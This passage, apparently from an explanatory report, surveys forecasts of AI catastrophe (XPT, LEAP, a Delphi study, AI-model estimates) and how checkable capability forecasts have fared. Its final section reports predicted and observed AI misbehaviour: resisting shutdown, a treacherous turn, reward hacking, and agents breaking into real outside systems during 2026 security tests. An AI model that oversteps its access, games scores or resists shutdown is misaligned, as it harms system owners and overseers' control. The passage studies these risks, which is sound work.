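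The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in population below 5,000. The median (middle) answer among 88 superforecasters was 2.13% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction. Among about 30 AI specialists, the medians were 12% and 3%. For catastrophe by 2030, the specialists' figure was 35 times the superforecasters', compared with about six times for 2100.

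Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for arguments that confirmed their views, since the outcomes were too distant to embarrass anyone. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

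Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower risks. In the top fifth of the AI specialists on this measure, the median for catastrophe by 2100 was 3% instead of 12%, but that group had only five members. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts with one another. These results are therefore weak evidence that the lower figures are right.

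The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, and its figures were low partly because participants doubted that very capable AI would arrive in time to do harm. When the organisers asked participants in a follow-up survey to assume that AI could cheaply replace all human labour by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. For anyone who now expects such AI within a few decades, 1% is therefore a better measure of the superforecasters' view of the danger than 0.38%.

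### A standing panel

The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's 339 experts, who come from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of over a tenth of humanity within five years, much the same threshold as in the tournament. Their median estimates were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

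The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the panel also gave estimates for two different futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and experts put the risk at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid one, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, and the estimates for the same dates are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

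These are conditional projections, like those for different emissions paths, except that LEAP's experts estimate the risk in each future by judgement instead of calculating it from tested physics. Their answers are easier to interpret than a single unconditional figure, but they are still projections.

Another of the panel's questions falls nearer the middle of the scale. Experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Accidents with other technologies have often killed 50 people or more, so forecasters have some base rates to start from.

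### The Delphi study

A Delphi study is designed to keep the benefits of discussion while reducing the pressure to agree with important people. Experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, then answer again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 specialists in late 2025 and reported the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The specialists came from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

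The experts considered 24 risks, from false information to AI-designed weapons. For each, they divided 100% probability among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or social harm on the scale of a global collapse of democracy. If organisations carried on as they were, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons development. With practical safety measures in place, five risks remained above 10%, including environmental harm and unemployment, and all 24 remained above 5%.

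If each of the 24 risks independently had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. The panel's answers don't imply a figure that high because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-designed bioweapon, for example, falls under at least two of them. Still, people who fill in 24 separate rows may put a few per cent in each without considering the combined chance.

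Saeri and colleagues write that the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Their figures are based on projections, although some of the smaller financial harms they cover resemble past events.

### Asking AI models

On 11 September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes the median of four leading AI models' answers to questions about catastrophe. The first four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Their median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. Individual answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

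The institute trusts the models mainly because the best of them has matched superforecasters on shorter-range questions. Models also don't tire, so researchers can ask for many variants of a forecast. For example, when researchers had each model assume faster AI progress over the next six months than it had forecast, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put one question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers, five times each at every setting. The question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no deadline. The models' median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the models gave between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who answered the same question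 had a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

The 241 models agree, but developers train them on much of the same text, which probably includes published expert polls. 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by later training. Counting the models as 241 extra experts would mean counting the same human opinions many times.

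Simple averaging less easily explains why more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from about 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. The more expensive models may assess the danger more accurately or may draw more on writing that warns about it, and this survey can't show which explanation is right.

Neither method makes the estimate more like an engineering-grade one. Researchers can easily ask a model the same question again, but getting the same answer doesn't show whether it is right.

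### How much of the spread comes from definitions

The group figures below are medians, except for the Delphi study's, which is a mean.

| Respondents | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Death of every human | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| Carlsmith | Outcome as bad as extinction | 2070 | 5% |
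| XPT, 88 superforecasters | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| XPT, 30 AI specialists | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| XPT, 88 superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.0001% / 0.03% / 0.38% |
| XPT, 29 AI specialists | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.02% / 1.1% / 3% |
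| LEAP experts | Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi study, 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable social harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | 21.5% |
| AIRO, four AI models | At least a tenth of humanity dies | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
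| 241 language models | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | 10% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of power | None | 5% |

LEAP's two rows for experts show the effect of definitions most clearly, because the same panel answered both questions in the same survey. The panel's estimate for 2050 was 31 times higher for the smaller harm than for the larger one.

A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, so LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is about 800 times the Delphi study's in deaths. The Delphi study also accepts a large enough financial loss instead of deaths, which makes its threshold even easier to reach. The cost of repairing the Year 2000 bug, for instance, would meet it if that cost counted as a loss. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easier to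 quantify.

The thresholds also imply very different dollar values per death. The Delphi study equates $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. LEAP's definition of its smaller event equates the same sum with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. One of AIRO's thresholds for lesser harms, 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, comes to $2.2 million per death.

Estimates also depend on the period and outcomes a question covers. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical to work through their disagreement. Their estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and the discussion closed only about one point of the gap. When the question covered the next thousand years and included major falls in population or very low well-being, the worried group's median was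 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

The way researchers combine answers can also change the result severalfold. The median answer from the 1,321 AI researchers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. If five people answer 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 70%, the median is 2% and the mean is nearly 17%. Saeri and colleagues report means, so their figures would probably look less alarming as medians.

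Some of the difference between the LEAP and Delphi estimates probably reflects real disagreement about AI. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller harm, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Combined with their 62% estimate, this implies a chance of about 16% by that date. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% by late 2030, even though its harm required a million deaths instead of 50 and the estimate covered only one of its 24 risks. The use of means and the inclusion of social harms could explain part of this difference. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), likewise concludes that definitions explain only part of the disagreement about advanced AI. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often still disagree.

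### How wording changes the answers

The XPT's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. In a follow-up, the organisers gave respondents from the same sample examples of low probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

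titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of uncertain people to stay close to whatever number they have just seen. People rarely use percentages below 1%, so a request for a percentage may pull answers upwards, while lightning and lotteries pull them down. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show how much each contributed. Either way, the public's 2% tells us almost nothing about what the public believes.

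The organisers did not run the same test on experts. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, in the discussion below its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, guessed that experts would shift less because most had already thought about the subject, and that superforecasters would too because they are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker would change an estimate 600-fold.

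Wording does affect experts' answers to other AI questions. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which explains some of the 69-year gap. But Sarma and colleagues note that a different framing can move the date by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

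Even careful organisers can misreport what they asked. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, LEAP's organisers asked in an earlier question what the panel's members would say about AI progress, but reported the answers as the probability of the progress itself. They corrected the description but said their main findings were unaffected.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

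The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They published this argument in 2024 and republished it in 2026, when p(doom) had become a topic of public discussion, adding that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. One is to count similar cases, as insurers do with drivers. There is no suitable set of similar past events, or reference class, for human extinction caused by AI. People have proposed the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of animal species, but neither shows whether humans could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

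Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate its probability from a tested theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. There is no such theory for AI, since the risk depends on inventions and on how governments behave.

The remaining basis for an estimate is the forecaster's own judgement. Listeners might trust a forecaster with a good record, but a good record on elections doesn't show skill at predicting extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better.

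That number is so large because nearly all the forecasts in the example concern ordinary events, on which the two agree. If someone scored only events that were in fact almost impossible, about 300 in a row failing to occur would be enough to show that a 1% estimate was too high. The real obstacle is the lack of a reference class, since there are not 300 events like AI extinction to score.

Narayanan and Kapoor support their criticism of these estimates with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The middle half of its AI specialists put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at between 0.25% and 12%. The forecasters' written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only speculation that anyone might offer. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people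 who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. Some scoring rules also impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess too high than too low.

Their conclusion about policy also depends on the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, a government that wants to stop companies from releasing open AI models must give them a justification stronger than a guess. They reject restrictions on AI development and recommend policies that would be worth having even if the risk were negligible.

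### Replies to the objection

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who decline to give a number still rely on a guess. Governments have to decide what to do about AI, and one that rejects a costly safety rule acts as if the risk were too low to justify the cost. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, so their own threshold is apparently around 0.015%.

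Asking for a number doesn't necessarily improve a judgement, though the reply is right that everyone who takes a position has some rough magnitude in mind. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives a 5% chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a vast eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Stating a number helps people find out where they disagree, but it can also lead someone who knows little about a subject to give a substantial probability.

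Another reply is that the same doubt undermines confident reassurance. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. If there is no reference class, theory or test, an estimate of 0.01% has no better support than an estimate of 10%.

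Narayanan and Kapoor respond that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. This is a view about the proper limits of the state and provides no evidence that AI is safe. Someone who thinks AI companies are endangering everyone else could just as well place the burden on the companies. Their argument gives strong reasons not to treat these estimates as measurements, but much weaker support for any particular policy.

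Forecasts of AI milestones can be checked against results, and some risk estimates can be partly checked too. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Anyone with access to the models and the test can check whether that condition holds. The 1.5% is much harder to check because, at that rate, such an epidemic would occur about once every 67 years. The estimate therefore falls between a checkable forecast and a projection, but closer to a projection.

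### Expressing ignorance without a single probability

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single number can't show how much of an estimate reflects ignorance. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, the probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, it is one in three.

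Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper one Plausibility, what remains of 100% after subtracting the evidence against it. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. An expert divides 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. For the die, the shares are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% may mean very different things. Lohn gets a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence on both sides. An expert with 25% evidence for, 75% against and no ignorance therefore gives the same estimate as one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. Similarly, a worried expert at 25% and a sceptic at 0.1% could see equally little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much evidence there is against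 it.

When an analyst combines experts' estimates, the result depends heavily on how the analyst interprets the remainder of each estimate. Suppose that two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, their evidence accumulates and the combined Belief in catastrophe is 32%. If the remainder is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, the experts mostly reinforce each other's optimism, and the combined Belief falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them. AI experts are not independent, because they have largely read the same arguments. For such cases Lohn recommends a different technique, similar to averaging, which doesn't count the shared evidence twice.

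Lohn concedes that the method's rules for combining evidence sometimes give paradoxical results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". His formula for probability also fails in simple cases. If an expert has 15% evidence for catastrophe, none against and 85% ignorance, the formula gives a probability of 100%, which is surely not what the expert means.

Reporting the evidence this way doesn't test whether the estimates are right, so they are still based on projections. Lohn's practical suggestion, which doesn't depend on the mathematics, is that policymakers who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

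## How well AI forecasters have done on questions that can be checked

Nobody can yet check an estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100. But many of the people who gave such estimates also forecast test scores, prices and company revenues, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. The forecasters generally expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This doesn't necessarily mean their estimates of catastrophe are too low, because someone can misjudge how fast a technology will improve and still be right about how much harm it will do.

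### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the XPT's 172 questions were known. They covered AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome on four measures of AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
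|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A low probability for the eventual result isn't a mistake in itself, because a forecaster has to spread her probability among many possible scores. But AI beat expectations on all four measures. The experts also gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. For MMLU, the experts gave 25% and the superforecasters 7.2%, a factor of about 3.5. Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better if the results were independent. The evidence is much weaker than that, because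 advances in the same kind of model lay behind all four results.

On climate technology, both groups instead overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts were further off on both questions, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

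These forecasters therefore did not generally underestimate technology. A likely reason for the difference is that a company can release better software as soon as training ends, whereas a hydrogen plant needs permits, steel and customers.

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Expertise still helped, since a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants.

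An outsider could therefore have matched the experts on many of these questions by extending the trend line on a graph. Neither rule helps forecast extinction, because both would predict that it won't happen even if it were about to.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people on the state of AI at the end of that year. The group was unusual in that three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better than humans would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their answers with the results. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and the last column shows how often it did.

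| Question | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, security competition tasks | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
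| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five tests, respondents' 80% ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, so they were very well calibrated. People who worry about AI catastrophe can evidently forecast test scores well. Respondents who expected AI to outperform humans by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

The forecasts were less accurate on questions less directly about the technology. Respondents expected about half the revenue the companies reached, and three times as much public concern as pollsters found. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. Respondents correctly thought it probably would for cybersecurity and for the ability to act independently. They gave only a 30% chance for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but OpenAI raised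 that rating too. The ratings describe what a model could help someone do, so even this question was about capability.

Underestimates became more common in 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own as a member of the LEAP panel. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

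Company leaders were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, though not by much. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but he thought it might slow down again, so he forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also gave too little weight to small early gains in test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

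Some of the people who issue the gravest warnings have predicted faster AI progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, describes AI taking over its own research and becoming powerful enough to take control from humanity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with the first year's results and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. For example, the scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. The scenario's revenue forecast was slightly too low.

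The record looks worse for people who make bold public predictions. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five such predictions, and four had missed. One was that AI would make radiologists obsolete, a prediction by Hinton, who also gave the 10% estimate. Another was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions are a very small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. It also counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, the same as one that never comes true, whereas Todd measured the delay.

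Safety researchers have also sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. The AI writer Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's staff had not expected a substantial speed-up either. When METR examined Anthropic's internal data, it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

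In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power it would take to train an AI as capable as a human, and when developers could afford it. Her central estimate put such an AI in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with correctly foreseeing that computing power would drive progress, which many critics doubted, but judges her date to be about twenty years too late. That judgment is also a forecast, because no such AI exists yet. Her forecast resembles the climate projections that got the physics right but assumed the wrong emissions.

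### A famous theorem and a chart of task lengths

LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million reward. But in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054. Todd put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

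On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude to produce 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof, and two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The institute that awards the prizes has not decided whether to give Alpöge the money, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but the LEAP question was only about the solution.

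The panel correctly judged the event more likely than not but misjudged its timing. If the experts' 60% were spread evenly over the years from the panel's start in mid-2025, it would imply only a 5% to 8% chance by November 2026. They may have had a different distribution in mind, but probably not one that made 2026 a likely year.

LEAP has also forecast METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of how AI agents are improving. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks to measure how long they take. It then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time a task takes people. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a three-hour horizon refers to the time people need, and agents usually finish such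 tasks several times faster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey about AI's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so nearly all of the increase expected over eight months came within three weeks.

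METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task AI can complete had been doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate from May, it would have passed eight hours in October and would reach about 14 hours by the end of December. The median expert had expected eight hours in 2030. The year isn't over, but the panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for 2026 is almost certainly far too low.

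The forecasters were therefore too cautious about the measure, but the measure may overstate AI's abilities. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in May that the widely shared version of the chart requires only 50% success and covers only software. The 80% version partly addresses the first objection. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on the chart doesn't mean that each doubling was equally hard.

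Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* offers more serious evidence, using data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff give to AI. Agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and staff who know a project may work up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is much messier. Faisal reports similar evidence from METR's November update. When METR asked models to design tests of AI that it could use in its own research, its staff judged none of the designs good enough.

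### Why capability forecasts need not carry over to harm

In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting how AI would develop each year up to 2026. He reviewed it in an interview with the editor Clara Collier, published as *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. Much of the essay proved accurate. Kokotajlo foresaw that developers would stop relying mainly on bigger models and would let models work for longer and check one another's output. For 2026, he expected useful AI assistants and no visible effect on economic growth. He also expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots by then, an estimate that was too low.

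Kokotajlo was wrong about the social damage from AI. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to grow until liberals and conservatives in the West used separate technologies. Many people who were sceptical about AI in 2021 shared this fear. The models became capable of producing the propaganda, but companies and governments used them for this less than he had feared, and some technology companies stopped trying to steer political debate. He told Collier that he had basically got this prediction wrong, although he is unsure how much covert propaganda exists.

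Kokotajlo also expected companies to build new chip factories faster than they did, though he said he hadn't quantified those predictions enough to judge them properly. Both he and Collier had an incentive to dwell on an essay that turned out well. Readers remember the essay because it was a success, and few people reread the 2021 forecasts that failed. Still, the propaganda example shows that predicting a technology and predicting its harm are different skills. Kokotajlo could work out the technology's next step from what already existed, but the harm depended on what people chose to do with it.

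The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the XPT's 38 short-run questions and their beliefs about each of the long-term risks it examined, and none was statistically significant. If forecasting skill carried over to the long-term risks, the most accurate participants would tend to agree about them, and an outsider could lean towards their estimates.

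This is a fairly weak test. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and someone may be good at forecasting hydrogen prices without understanding language models. With so few questions, luck makes it harder to tell good forecasters from ordinary ones, which pushes any correlation towards zero. The result gives no basis for saying that the better forecasters take one side, but it doesn't prove that forecasting skill is irrelevant to judging catastrophe.

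It is tempting to look only at AI, where the experts did better in the short run and also gave much higher estimates of catastrophe than the superforecasters. A simplified version of the estimate shows what this can support:

P(catastrophe) = P(very capable AI) × P(catastrophe | very capable AI)

Suppose a sceptic and a worried expert both see a 30% chance of very capable AI by 2050. The sceptic thinks such AI would have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the expert thinks 40%, so their overall estimates of catastrophe are 0.3% and 12%. If both then raise their estimate of the chance of very capable AI to 90% after rapid progress, their overall estimates triple to 0.9% and 36%, and the expert's is still forty times the sceptic's.

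The test scores are mainly evidence about the first factor. Faster progress may also affect the second a little by leaving less time to make systems safe, but nobody has measured how much. Forecasters have had no feedback on the second factor.

Specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. Scott Alexander argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the next task is to find out how this success declines as questions become less ordinary.

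The case for scepticism has nonetheless weakened where it depended on slow progress. Some people thought the danger was small because they expected very capable AI to be many decades away, and the superforecasters' estimates in 2022 were low partly for that reason. In 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's rapid advance in mathematics, and Todd recalls that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". AI has since solved hundreds of open problems. Anyone who thought catastrophe unlikely mainly because they expected slow progress ought to have raised their estimate.

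Sceptics can still have other reasons for doubt, such as confidence that developers will keep capable systems under control. Naam's figures are also consistent with a narrower scepticism about the pace of progress, which holds that AI is advancing quickly at work a computer can check and more slowly at everything else.

Reactions to the Riemann proof show this disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to warn about AI, wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* takes this seriously, but suggests that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming.

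### Predictions of how AI would misbehave

Some safety researchers have predicted specific kinds of misbehaviour that developers can look for in existing systems. This puts such predictions closer to the engineering end of the scale than any probability of extinction. They also bear on the second factor, about which test scores reveal little.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an advanced system with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and resist being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described a more mundane fault, reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its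 designers wanted.

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. METR investigated one incident and found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic reviewed four others and concluded that its models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

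| Prediction | Year | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with almost any goal will seek resources and resist being switched off | 2008 | Agents gained access they should not have had, in pursuit of a task | Partly supported; the breaches were not a test of resistance to shutdown |
| AI will behave well until it is strong enough to win | 2014 | Weaker systems misbehaved openly | Wrong as a description of these systems; untested for stronger ones |
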